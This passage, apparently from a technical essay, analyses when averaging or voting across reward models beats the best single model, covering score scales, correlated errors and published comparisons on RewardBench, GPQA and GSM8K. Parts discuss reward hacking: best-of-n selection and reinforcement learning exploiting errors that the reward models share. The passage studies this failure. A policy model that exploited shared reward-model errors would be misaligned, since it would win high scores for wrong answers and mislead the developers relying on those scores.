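The total is 79.2%, almost 11 points below the best model alone.

If the two weaker models are each right with probability p, they outvote a mistaken best model with probability 0.1p² and a correct one with probability 0.9(1 − p)². The vote beats the best model alone when the first probability is larger, which requires p/(1 − p) > 3, so p must exceed 75%.

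Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that a simple majority of three independent voters beats the best voter if the other two voters' ideal weights add up to more than the best voter's. A voter who is right with probability p has an ideal weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), a result from Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The weight is 2.20 for a voter who is right 90% of the time, 1.10 for one who is right 75% of the time, and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time.

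With four voters at 60% beside the one at 90%, the majority's accuracy falls further, to 78.6%. Adding more 60% voters then raises it, but it takes 32 of them to overtake the single good one. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Karotkin and Paroush (2003) with the general finding that adding much less competent voters can lower a majority's accuracy at first. This recovery also requires the voters to be independent. The same paper describes a 1989 result in which one highly influential source of opinion limits the group's accuracy, however large the group becomes. Preference data shared by many reward models could act as such a source.

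In *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II*, Berend and Sapir (2002) studied how often the best of three voters is better than the majority. They drew the voters' accuracies at random from between 50% and 100%, using distributions that ranged from mostly poor voters to mostly good ones. The first column below follows from their formula for the distribution of accuracies.

| Average accuracy of a voter | Best voter is the better choice | Majority is the better choice |
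|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 6% |
| 75% (all accuracies equally likely) | 68% | 32% |
| 87.5% | 36% | 64% |
| 95.5% | 14% | 86% |

The best voter beats the majority most often when voters are generally poor, because one of three may then be decent while the other two are close to guessing. When nearly all are good, two who agree are usually more likely to be right than the third. A task outside most models' training data resembles the first row. However, Berend and Sapir assume that the group knows which voter is best. The percentages also show only how often each rule is better, not by how much.

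A single voter can beat a very large electorate. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (2021) gives conditions under which this becomes almost certain as the number of voters n grows. Ability must vary enough for the top voter to be nearly perfect, and average accuracy must exceed one half by no more than a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). If average accuracy stays clearly above one half, a large enough independent electorate will be right almost every time.

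### Scale

So far, we have assumed that all the models use the same scale. Public reward models use different scales, so averaging their raw scores gives each model influence in proportion to how widely its scores vary.

For example, suppose the good model gives scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an out-of-distribution model gives unbounded scores with a standard deviation of 4. The two models score a correct and an incorrect answer as follows.

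| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Gap in raw points | Gap in the model's own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.95 | 0.15 | +0.80 | +3.2 |
| Out-of-distribution model | 3.10 | 4.20 | −1.10 | −0.3 |
| Mean of raw scores | 2.025 | 2.175 | −0.15 | |

Relative to the spread of its own scores, the good model scores the correct answer much higher than the incorrect one, while the other model scores the incorrect answer only slightly higher. The incorrect answer still gets the higher average score because the second model's scores vary 16 times as much.

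Scale also changes how much noise the average can tolerate. Return to two models with independent errors, and multiply all the weaker model's scores by c. The sum of the scores now contains 1 + c units of true quality, and its noise has variance s² + c²t². It ranks answers better than the good model alone if (1 + c)²/(s² + c²t²) > 1/s², which simplifies to

t² < (1 + 2/c)s²

With c = 1, this is the earlier limit of three times. With c = 10, it falls to 1.2 times, because the weaker model's scores almost entirely determine the average. A partner for the 80% model would then need an accuracy of 77.9% rather than 68.6%.

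Normalisation solves only part of this. If a developer rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 on each prompt, a model that scored three answers at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 will give them 0.5, 1 and 0. The 0.02 gap between its highest and lowest scores, which may well be noise, now counts as much as the good model's strongest preference. Normalising over a large set of answers avoids this problem, but it still gives a model that performs at chance as much spread as the best model, and all of that spread is noise.

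Replacing scores with ranks doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cautions against adding ranks from different judges as if they measured the same thing, and suggests fitting each judge's scores to a common target on separate data. For a task outside the models' training data, this fitting requires trustworthy labels from that task, since a conversion fitted to ordinary chat may not hold for physics.

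### Models trained for different aims

A reward model that is accurate on one kind of task can still rank a wrong answer above the right one on another. Nguyen and colleagues give the example that creativity matters a great deal in judging a story, while correctness matters more in judging a mathematical solution. They argue that averaging scores exposes training to conflicting preferences from models that don't suit the task.

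Suppose a policy using best-of-3 sampling writes three answers to a physics question. Answer A is correct but terse. Answer B is clear and friendly but contains a sign error, and answer C is wrong and unremarkable. All scores are on a common scale.

| | A (correct) | B (wrong, polished) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Out-of-distribution model 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
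| Out-of-distribution model 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.433 |

The good model on its own picks A. The mean picks B, and so would a majority vote or the minimum score.

Of the two out-of-distribution models, model 2 contributes far more to this mistake. Model 1 scores the answers almost equally, and averaging it with the good model alone would leave A ahead by 0.70 to 0.50. Model 2 rewards polish heavily, and its gap of 0.7 in favour of B is larger than the good model's gap of 0.5 in favour of A. Someone without the answer key couldn't tell from the scores that model 2 is the one to distrust. The good model would look like the outlier, because the other two both rank B first.

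With more models, a much weaker preference is enough. Suppose the good model puts the correct answer 1 point ahead of a wrong one, and each of the other J − 1 models puts the wrong one ahead by b points. The gap between the two averages is (1 − (J − 1)b)/J, so the wrong answer wins if

b > 1/(J − 1)

With two models, the second can mislead the average only if it prefers the wrong answer as strongly as the good model prefers the right one. With ten, each of the other nine needs to prefer the wrong answer by only 0.11 points, about a ninth as much. Adding models therefore makes averaging more vulnerable to a shared lean, although it made averaging safer against independent noise by raising the limit from 3 to 11. This makes a shared preference for style a far better candidate than random noise for explaining why a large average loses.

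Such a preference can be easy to miss on ordinary prompts. If the policy's better answers also tend to be better written, a model that rewards polish will often rank them correctly. It fails when the more polished answer is the less correct one, as with A and B. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the policy will produce one that is polished but incorrect.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, the winning answer's average score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) in expectation, where n is the number of answers sampled and v measures the size of the error that remains after averaging the models' scores (for normally distributed errors, its variance). Going from 4 answers to 64 raises this bound by 73%. If the models' errors have a shared part and independent individual parts, averaging J models divides only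 the variance of the individual parts by J. For ten models whose error variance is half shared and half individual, v falls from 1 to 0.55, which lowers the bound by only 26%.

Choosing B is a mistake only if the developer wants correct physics above all. Someone building a general assistant may want answers that are both correct and pleasant to read, and could deliberately average a correctness model with a style model. Even then, equal weights treat a point of style as worth a point of correctness, which few people would accept for a physics answer with a sign error.

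## What do comparisons with RewardBench models show?

Averaging real reward models of uneven quality often does worse than using the best one. In two studies, averaging even lost to the top-ranked model on the leaderboard, which a developer could have chosen without seeing the task. But most of the losses are only a few points, and combining the models sometimes works better.

Four studies have run this comparison. Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged the scores of the top ten RewardBench models to pick one answer out of 100. Nguyen and colleagues used four RewardBench models to label training data for a policy. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, also labeled training data, using four small models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, but took a majority vote instead of an average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tests every subset of five reward models on grade-school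 mathematics.

| Study | Pool | What the scores decide | Best single model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Top ten on RewardBench | Best of 100 answers | 72.7% | 69.1% (average) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four RewardBench models of about 7 billion parameters | Training pairs for a policy | 74.87% | 73.65% (average) |
| Wu and Lu | Four small models from RewardBench 2 | Better of two answers | 81.43% on HelpSteer3, 87.65% on RewardBench 2 | 83.17% and 85.64% (vote) |
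| *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* | Five models from three families | Best of 32 answers | 7.5% | 10.0% (average) |

"Best single model" means different things in these rows. Saad-Falcon, Nguyen and their colleagues used the top model on the leaderboard. For Wu and Lu, the table gives the model that turned out to be best in hindsight. The 7.5% is for a model that the researchers chose without looking at the test prompts, so it fits neither definition.

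### Picking one answer out of many

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta, write 100 answers to each question in four tests. MATH500 and GPQA Diamond are versions of MATH and GPQA, the mathematics and science tests described earlier. MMLU College and the harder MMLU Pro consist of exam questions. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer. Its last column gives the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100, which is the highest score any method could achieve.

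| Test | First answer | Leaderboard best | Average of top ten | Most common answer | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 49.7% | 41.3% | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 86.0% | 88.1% | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 77.0% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Mean | 68.4% | 72.7% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 91.9% |

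The average lost to the leaderboard's top model by 8.4 points on GPQA Diamond, 5.6 on MMLU Pro and 2.8 on MATH500, and beat it by 2.1 on MMLU College. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give no margins of error. Each test has between 500 and 719 questions, so the gap between two methods has a standard error of roughly two to three points. The results on MATH500 and MMLU College could therefore be due to chance. The GPQA gap and the overall gap of 3.7 points are too large for that.

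On MATH500 and GPQA, the ten models' average also did worse than taking the first answer. First-answer accuracy matches the share of correct answers among all 100 samples, so it is also the accuracy expected from picking at random. By a rough estimate, random picking would score within about 2.4 points of that accuracy 19 times out of 20. The average's result falls within that range on GPQA and just below it on MATH500. The average was close to useless for choosing among these answers, and may have been slightly harmful in mathematics.

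GPQA is a hard test for any selection method because fewer than ten of the 100 answers were correct on 37% of its questions. On those questions, a reward model must pick out the few correct answers from more than 90 wrong ones, and overrating just one wrong answer can make it fail.

Choosing the most common final answer requires no reward model, and overall it scored within half a point of the top model on the RewardBench leaderboard. On MATH500 it beat both that model and score averaging by a wide margin. A developer whose questions have short, checkable answers should probably try it before either of them.

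*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* has a result less favourable to the single reward model. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset. The researchers kept 120 of the problems for the final test. The best single reward model picked a correct answer on 9 of them, and the mean of all five reward models did so on 12. The mean's lead of 2.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from 6.7 points in its favour to 0.8 points against it.

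This test is too small to settle much. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, and 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 answers. Random picking would have found about four correct answers. Both methods found more than that but missed most of the correct answers available.

The single model was also barely better than the rest of its pool. The mean of all five beat the typical member by 2.8 points, so the typical member scored about 7.2%, compared with 7.5% for the chosen model. Either the five models were about equally good at this task, or the researchers' labelled problems had so few correct answers that they were a poor guide to which model was best. An average should do well in either case.

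The difference was clearer in how much the scores exaggerated quality. The single model overrated its selected answers by 0.104 more than the mean did on the study's common scale, with an interval of 0.067 to 0.144. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a single model is easier to overoptimise. The exaggeration matters to someone who uses the winning score to estimate quality, but it doesn't necessarily make the winning answer worse.

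Nguyen and colleagues also tried best-of-n on tasks with long documents, measuring the chosen answers by their overlap with a reference answer. When Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, using the reward model ranked best on the leaderboard beat averaging the reward models' scores by 35.12 to 34.51 on questions about one document, 35.83 to 35.52 on questions about several, and 34.26 to 32.38 on summaries. When Mistral-7B wrote the answers, averaging lost on all four kinds of task, by 1.4 to 2.3 points.

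### Training a policy on the scores

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO for ten rounds, with 30 new answers to each prompt in every round. They tested it on GSM8K, MMLU and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning. The table shows the trained policy's accuracy with each source of scores.

| Source of scores | Mean | GSM8K | MMLU | StrategyQA |
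|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 71.83 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 80.41 |
| Qwen (hindsight best) | 75.13 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 84.79 |
| Zephyr (leaderboard best) | 74.87 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 84.29 |
| Eurus | 72.84 | 71.13 | 66.26 | 81.15 |
| OLMo | 71.62 | 68.91 | 65.74 | 80.23 |
| Average of the four scores | 73.65 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 82.96 |
| Pairs with the most agreement | 75.41 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 84.03 |

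Training with the top-ranked reward model on the leaderboard raised mean accuracy by 3.04 points. Training with the average of the four models' scores raised it by 1.82 points, about 40% less. Averaging did no better than picking one of the four models at random, which would give an accuracy of 73.62 on average. The top-ranked model was a good choice here, only a quarter of a point behind the model that turned out to be best.

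When the team repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B as the policy, averaging the reward models' scores did even worse. Using the top reward model on the leaderboard gave a result of 59.30, picking one at random would have given 58.22 on average, and score averaging gave 57.22. Score averaging was below the random pick on all three tests.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. The leaderboard best has five runs, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across them was 0.09 to 0.22 points, depending on the test. If the score average varies about as much, its deficit of 2.22 points on GSM8K is far larger than the noise from training, while its deficit of 0.11 on MMLU could be noise. But repeated training runs don't measure how much the results depend on which questions are in the test, and StrategyQA's test set has only 556 questions.

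For open-ended requests from real users, the team compared each policy only with one trained by the team's own routing method. The routing policy won 72.69% of comparisons against the policy trained on the score average, and between 56.34% (Zephyr) and 66.72% (OLMo) against the policies trained on single models. By this indirect measure, averaging the scores did worse than using any one of the models alone.

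Nguyen and colleagues blame conflicting preferences among the reward models. They measured how often the models preferred the same answer in pairs that Llama-3-8B wrote for MMLU questions, using an F1 score that would be about 0.5 for two models choosing at random. Qwen and Zephyr, the two best at reasoning on RewardBench, agreed at 0.77. Qwen agreed with Eurus at 0.58 and with OLMo at only 0.43, so OLMo's preferences on these questions were unrelated or slightly opposed to Qwen's. Training on OLMo alone left the policy a little worse than before, and an equal-weight average includes OLMo's preferences in every label. Agreement was even lower on the open-ended requests.

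Combining reward models can still work when they disagree, however. For the last row of the table, the team sampled 100 pairs of answers per prompt and kept the ten on which the four models agreed most. The resulting policy beat the one trained on the leaderboard best, and it stayed ahead over five runs, by 75.26 to 74.82. This isn't a clean comparison of voting with averaging, because the method trains on the ten clearest pairs out of 100, while the score average labels ten pairs chosen at random. With Mistral-7B, the method reached 59.09, just behind the leaderboard best, and its accuracy fell as the team added weaker models to the pool.

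Wu and Lu trained policies with DPO on labels from four single models and on labels from a majority vote among them. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best single model on four of the five tests.

| Test | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Majority vote | Range of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.86 | 60.75 | 56.02–60.37 |
| MT-Bench | 56.25 | 53.75 | 52.50–53.75 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 64.80 | 63.40 | 59.60–63.20 |
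| GSM8K | 74.22 | 74.22 | 72.78–74.53 |
| MMLU | 57.03 | 56.71 | 56.00–56.57 |

The first three rows measure chat quality against the untrained policy, which would score 50. The vote never beat the GRM model, but it did at least as well as each of the other three models on the chat tests and MMLU. So it would have been a reasonable choice for a developer who didn't know which model to trust. The differences are also small. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, so the vote's 2.5-point deficit there amounts to two conversations.

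### Model size and score scales

Even if every reward model had been trained for the task, averaging their scores could also lose to picking the best model if one model were much larger than the rest or if the scores were on different scales.

Differences in model size are a serious problem in the comparison by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The top leaderboard model in their comparison appears to be INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters. They do not name the ten models they averaged, but their list of 21 reward models includes only two others with more than 27 billion parameters, both built for mathematics. If the ten came from that list, at least seven had 27 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models usually have more scientific knowledge, so the average may have lost on GPQA because it gave several much smaller models the same weight as a 70-billion-parameter one.

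But the average also lost in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where all four models have about 7 billion parameters. In Wu and Lu's pool, the largest model was the least accurate. Differences in size can make a pool uneven, but so can other differences between models of equal size.

Differences in scale are harder to rule out. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe normalising scores either by mapping a model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, or by using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. They don't say which method, if either, they applied to the average of the top ten. With the first method, one extreme score can squeeze all of a model's other scores into a narrow band, which reduces that model's influence for no good reason.

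Nguyen and colleagues did not normalise their scores. Their four reward models are chat models, and the score for an answer is the log-likelihood that the chat model assigns to it, which is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). They argue that normalisation is unnecessary because they use the scores only to rank answers, but this is correct only for a single model, not for an average of several.

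Suppose one chat model assigns an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and another assigns −1.0. The first scores a 100-token answer at −50 and a 200-token answer at −100, while the second scores them at −100 and −200. The second model's gap is twice as wide, so it has twice the influence on the average, although nothing in these scores shows that it is more accurate. Both gaps also come entirely from length. Every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so all four models tend to give short answers higher scores, and averaging can't remove this shared bias.

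The bare log-likelihood is also an odd measure of quality because it leaves out the reference model that DPO compares probabilities against. Without that comparison, the score partly reflects how predictable the text is.

I suspect that differences in scale between the models' scores explain a good part of the average's poor results in this study. Picking one of the four models at random for each batch of training prompts, which never mixes scales, gave a mean accuracy of 74.74, more than a point higher than with averaged scores, even though both methods used the same unsuitable models. Rerunning the average with normalised scores would show how much of the loss remains.

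### What happens with a majority vote

Wu and Lu measured how often each of four reward models, and a majority vote of the four, preferred the correct answer in a pair. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and from RewardBench 2. Voting avoids the problem of scale, so their results are a useful check on the other studies.

| Test | Mistral-RM | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Skywork-V2-0.6B | Majority vote |
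|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 77.54 | 81.43 | 79.51 | 81.14 | 83.17 |
| RewardBench 2, all pairs | 77.61 | 87.65 | 85.88 | 85.34 | 85.64 |
| Factuality | 75.44 | 84.33 | 80.04 | 77.64 | 77.74 |
| Precise instructions | 59.22 | 68.44 | 67.38 | 70.92 | 67.73 |
| Mathematics | 78.76 | 81.18 | 79.03 | 90.05 | 85.75 |
| Safety | 85.10 | 96.00 | 97.60 | 92.70 | 96.50 |
| Focus | 75.61 | 95.73 | 90.85 | 92.38 | 90.85 |

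The vote beat the best of the four models by 1.7 points on HelpSteer3, where the models are within four points of one another, but lost to the best one by 2.0 points on RewardBench 2, where they are ten points apart. Zhang and colleagues' average of two multimodal reward models showed the same pattern.

The best single model in each category of RewardBench 2 beat the vote, but no one model was best in all five. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model was best on factuality and focus, the Skywork model on precise instructions and mathematics, and the smaller GRM model on safety. The vote beat the 3-billion-parameter GRM model, the best overall, in mathematics and slightly on safety. A developer who had to choose one model for all five categories would still have done better with that model than with the vote, but only because of factuality. Working back from the percentages, about 957 of the 2,939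 pairs tested factuality, and the vote got 63 fewer of them right than that model did. The vote got four more right across the other four categories combined.

On factuality, the vote was less accurate than even the average of its four members, at 77.74% against 79.36%. If ties were broken by a coin toss, this could happen only if a model that disagreed with the other three was right more often than wrong. But two-against-two ties are common with four voters, and Wu and Lu do not say how they broke them. Counting ties as mistakes would also lower the vote's accuracy.

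The models' mistakes overlapped a good deal on HelpSteer3 as well. If four models with these accuracies made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. The actual vote was right 83% of the time.

Wu and Lu removed every pair that all four models got wrong, because they were testing how well a router could choose among the models, and no choice could succeed on those pairs. This makes every accuracy higher than it would be on the full data. It can't change whether the vote beats a given model, since the vote also fails whenever all four models do. But because all four models share the removed errors, their mistakes must overlap more in the full data than in these figures.

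The vote's less accurate labels also produced a weaker policy. In a separate experiment, Wu and Lu trained policies on the 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, for which they knew the correct labels. The vote labelled 85.64% of pairs correctly and the 3-billion-parameter GRM model 87.65%. The policy trained on the GRM model's labels beat the one trained on the vote's labels on all five tests, by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

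### The same rule with a different pool

Besides taking a plain average of the top ten RewardBench models, Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged all 33 of their scoring models, including the language-model judges and some reward models that check each step of a solution.

The average of all 33 models did far better. The team's weighted method beat the plain averages in this experiment by 2.4 to 10.1 points, with the largest gap on GPQA Diamond. The weighted method picked a correct answer on 72.1% of GPQA questions, so the plain average of all 33 must have scored about 62%. The team also fitted a curve to the plain average's results as the number of answers grew, and it levels off at nearly the same figure, 61%. That is about 12 points above the leaderboard's top model and 20 above the average of the top ten.

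The additional members were probably better suited to the task. The judges usually reason through an answer before giving a verdict, and several of the step-by-step models specialise in mathematics. The team had also dropped reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, a step that requires labels. The scale of the judges' scores may also have helped. A verdict is either 0 or 1, which typically varies more than a score spread between those values, so each judge may have counted for more than a typical reward model.

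When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the correct answers to rank their scoring models, a plain average of the best five or the best ten beat the single best one on both GPQA and MMLU Pro, two of the tests on which the average of the top RewardBench models lost. An equal-weight average can therefore work well on very hard questions if its members are good at them, which a high position on RewardBench did not ensure.

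### Were the weaker models out of distribution?

The four studies establish that when reward models differ in quality, an average or a vote often does worse than the best single model. None of the studies varies only whether a reward model is out of distribution, so they don't establish that unfamiliar data caused the differences in quality.

The vote lost on RewardBench 2. Wu and Lu label their results there "out-of-distribution" because the benchmark was new to their router, the small model that picks a reward model for each pair. They had trained the router on HelpSteer3 and another preference dataset. The experiment doesn't show whether RewardBench 2 was less familiar than HelpSteer3 to the four reward models.

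The results on exam questions are more suggestive. The average of the top ten had its largest loss on GPQA, which is very different from ordinary chat. Yet the same average won on MMLU College, which covers biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science and medicine. If unfamiliar subjects were the main problem, the average should have done badly on both tests. The tests differ more obviously in difficulty. The policy's first answer was right 82.6% of the time on MMLU College and 42.9% on GPQA. A reward model may identify a correct answer to a college physics question even if its preference data included little physics, because the language model it started from had already learned the material.

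Nguyen and colleagues tried to imitate out-of-distribution reward models by adding random noise to the scores. They used this only to compare ways of choosing one model at a time, not to test the average. It would also have been an easy test for an average, because averaging reduces independent noise far more than it reduces a shared preference for the wrong answers.

There is little direct evidence of such a shared preference in these pools. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04 between the scores of any two of their models, which at face value leaves almost no room for a shared preference. But that figure is suspiciously low, because two models whose scores each correlated at 0.4 with correctness would correlate with each other at 0.16 even if they had nothing else in common. The figure also describes the team's wider collection of scoring models,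 and the top ten from RewardBench may be much more alike.

A direct test would train copies of one base model, some on chat preferences alone and others on chat preferences plus graduate science. Researchers could put all the scores on a common scale, then replace copies of one kind with copies of the other and measure how well the average score performs on science questions. This would vary the models' familiarity with the task while keeping their size, architecture and score scale the same.

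## What can disagreement between reward models reveal?

A developer who has only the scores can see how much the reward models disagree, but not which of them are out of distribution. If two models rank the same two answers in opposite orders, at least one is wrong about quality, but the scores don't show which. In the physics example above, the only good model looked like the outlier. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the models are right than it seems, because all of them can make the same mistake.

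### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab, puts all the models on a common scale and then splits each score into three parts:

score = quality + prompt offset + error

The prompt offset is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it can't change which answer scores highest, but the error can because it differs from answer to answer.

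In the simplest case, model j's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and the uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. If every uⱼ has the same variance and the prompt offsets are equal, then

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the J scores for one answer. It depends only on Var(u), the part of the error that averaging reduces, and not on Var(c), the shared part, which averaging leaves unchanged.

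The table compares two pools of four models. In both, each model's error has a total variance of 1.

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Pool B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The models in pool B disagree a ninth as much as those in pool A, but their average has almost three times the error variance of pool A's average. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would wrongly choose pool B.

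When all the models have the same error variance, a formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The result is the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Pool A has ρ = 0.1 and is equivalent to 3.1 independent models, while pool B has ρ = 0.9 and is equivalent to 1.1. At ρ = 0.5, four models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and ten to 1.8. However many models the developer adds, the number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ = 0.5.

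### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Computing ρ requires the models' errors, but a developer sees only their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the part of the error that the models share. For any amount h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, adding h to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. Any statistic computed from the scores therefore also stays the same, even though the shared error has changed.

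Suppose four models all score a long answer at 2 and a short one at 1. The scores would be the same whether the long answer is a point better or the two are equally good and all four models add a point for length.

Telling these cases apart requires either an outside check, such as human labels, an answer key or a program that runs the code, or an assumption about how the errors arise. The check can itself be noisy. If a developer treats a stronger reward model's scores as the true quality, they subtract the same noisy number from every model's score, so the noise looks exactly like an error that all the models share. In a simulation where the true error variance of the average score was 0.625, a check with a noise variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.121.

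Two checks with independent noise remove this distortion, and in the simulation they brought the estimate back to 0.62. Independent checks are hard to find, though. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at most one of the models can have measured quality well on the open-ended prompts.

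### Why more search requires less shared error

The earlier bound on how much the winning score exaggerates quality is √(2v ln n), where n is the number of answers and v is the error variance of the average. It holds if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. When v is 1, the bound is 1.67 points for 4 answers, 2.63 for 32 and 3.72 for 1,000. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error in the sample, which grows slowly with sample size. The bound is somewhat loose for normal errors. In simulations, the largest of 32 errors averaged about 79% of it.

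If each score is within a fixed bound of the answer's true quality, the highest-scoring answer is worse than the best answer in the sample by at most twice that bound. A worse answer can win only if its error exceeds the best answer's error by at least the difference in quality. That difference can reach twice the bound only when the winner is scored too high by the full bound and the best answer too low by the same amount.

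The formula shows how far extra models can make up for sampling more answers. Suppose a developer will tolerate as much exaggeration as the bound allows with one model and 4 answers, but wants to sample 1,000. Since ln 1,000 is about five times ln 4, v has to fall to a fifth of its original value. That takes five models if their errors are independent and nine if their errors correlate at 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, v can't fall below half its original value, so even an unlimited number of models would allow only 16 answers.

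A rare shared error is more dangerous because it breaks the assumption about tails. Suppose all the models overrate one answer in a thousand by 5 points, and their other errors are independent with a variance of 1. The shared error adds only 0.025 to each model's error variance, and the resulting correlation of about 0.02 between the models' errors looks harmless. Best-of-4 sampling draws such an answer 0.4% of the time, but best-of-1,000 sampling draws one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can find shared errors in a similar way, as with the lists that several of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated.

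### How much real models' errors overlap

Afrin and Shihab measured the overlap for four public reward models (two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) on answers from two small language models. They used a held-out Llama-based reward model as the check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers act as judges. In one task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer. Another task used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

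| Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models, first set of answers | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Four reward models, second set of answers | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Nine judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Three forecasters | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The formula gives the correlations in the first two rows and the effective number in the last row. For comparison, errors in human crowds typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although those of professional economic forecasters correlate more strongly.

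The figures for the four reward models probably exaggerate their overlap, because the check was also a reward model, with noise of its own. If that noise had a variance of 0.5, for example, the effective number in the first row would be about 2.0 instead of 1.56. Ambiguous questions could have exaggerated the judges' overlap too, since a debatable label makes all nine look wrong together. But on questions where at least 80% of the human labels agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

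On the sentence pairs, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges were still right more often when they were unanimous, 90.9% of the time compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. A developer could reasonably send the disputed cases to people first, but about one in eleven of the unanimous judgments would still be wrong.

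Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Two judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 if they came from the same developer and 0.39 if they didn't, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. On RewardBench, the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, the same kind of loss as in the reward-model comparisons.

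A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests why the best models might overlap so much. It used the answers of 71 language models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on the second (13% by chance). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

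If reward models inherit this pattern from the language models they start from, the top ten models on a leaderboard would tend to fail together. Reward models may also share mistakes with the policy. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reward model might similarly give high scores to mistakes made by a policy that resembles its own base model.

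### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole pool fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. If their errors are independent, all three fail together on 12.5% of questions. If the number of wrong models is always odd, and the four possible patterns (any one model wrong, or all three) are equally common, any two models' errors are still uncorrelated, but all three fail together on 25% of questions. If the number is always even, again with four equally common patterns, pairs are still uncorrelated, but the three models never all fail together.

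In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared the predicted and actual rates at which 67 language models all failed on the same problem. On MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction was accurate for a pool of two models but got worse as the pool grew.

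A simple explanation is that all the models get some of the same questions wrong. If this happens on 5% of questions, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and ten all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models beyond ten barely lowers that rate. No vote or routing rule can recover a correct answer that no model gave. The same applies to reward models when they all prefer the wrong answer in a pair.

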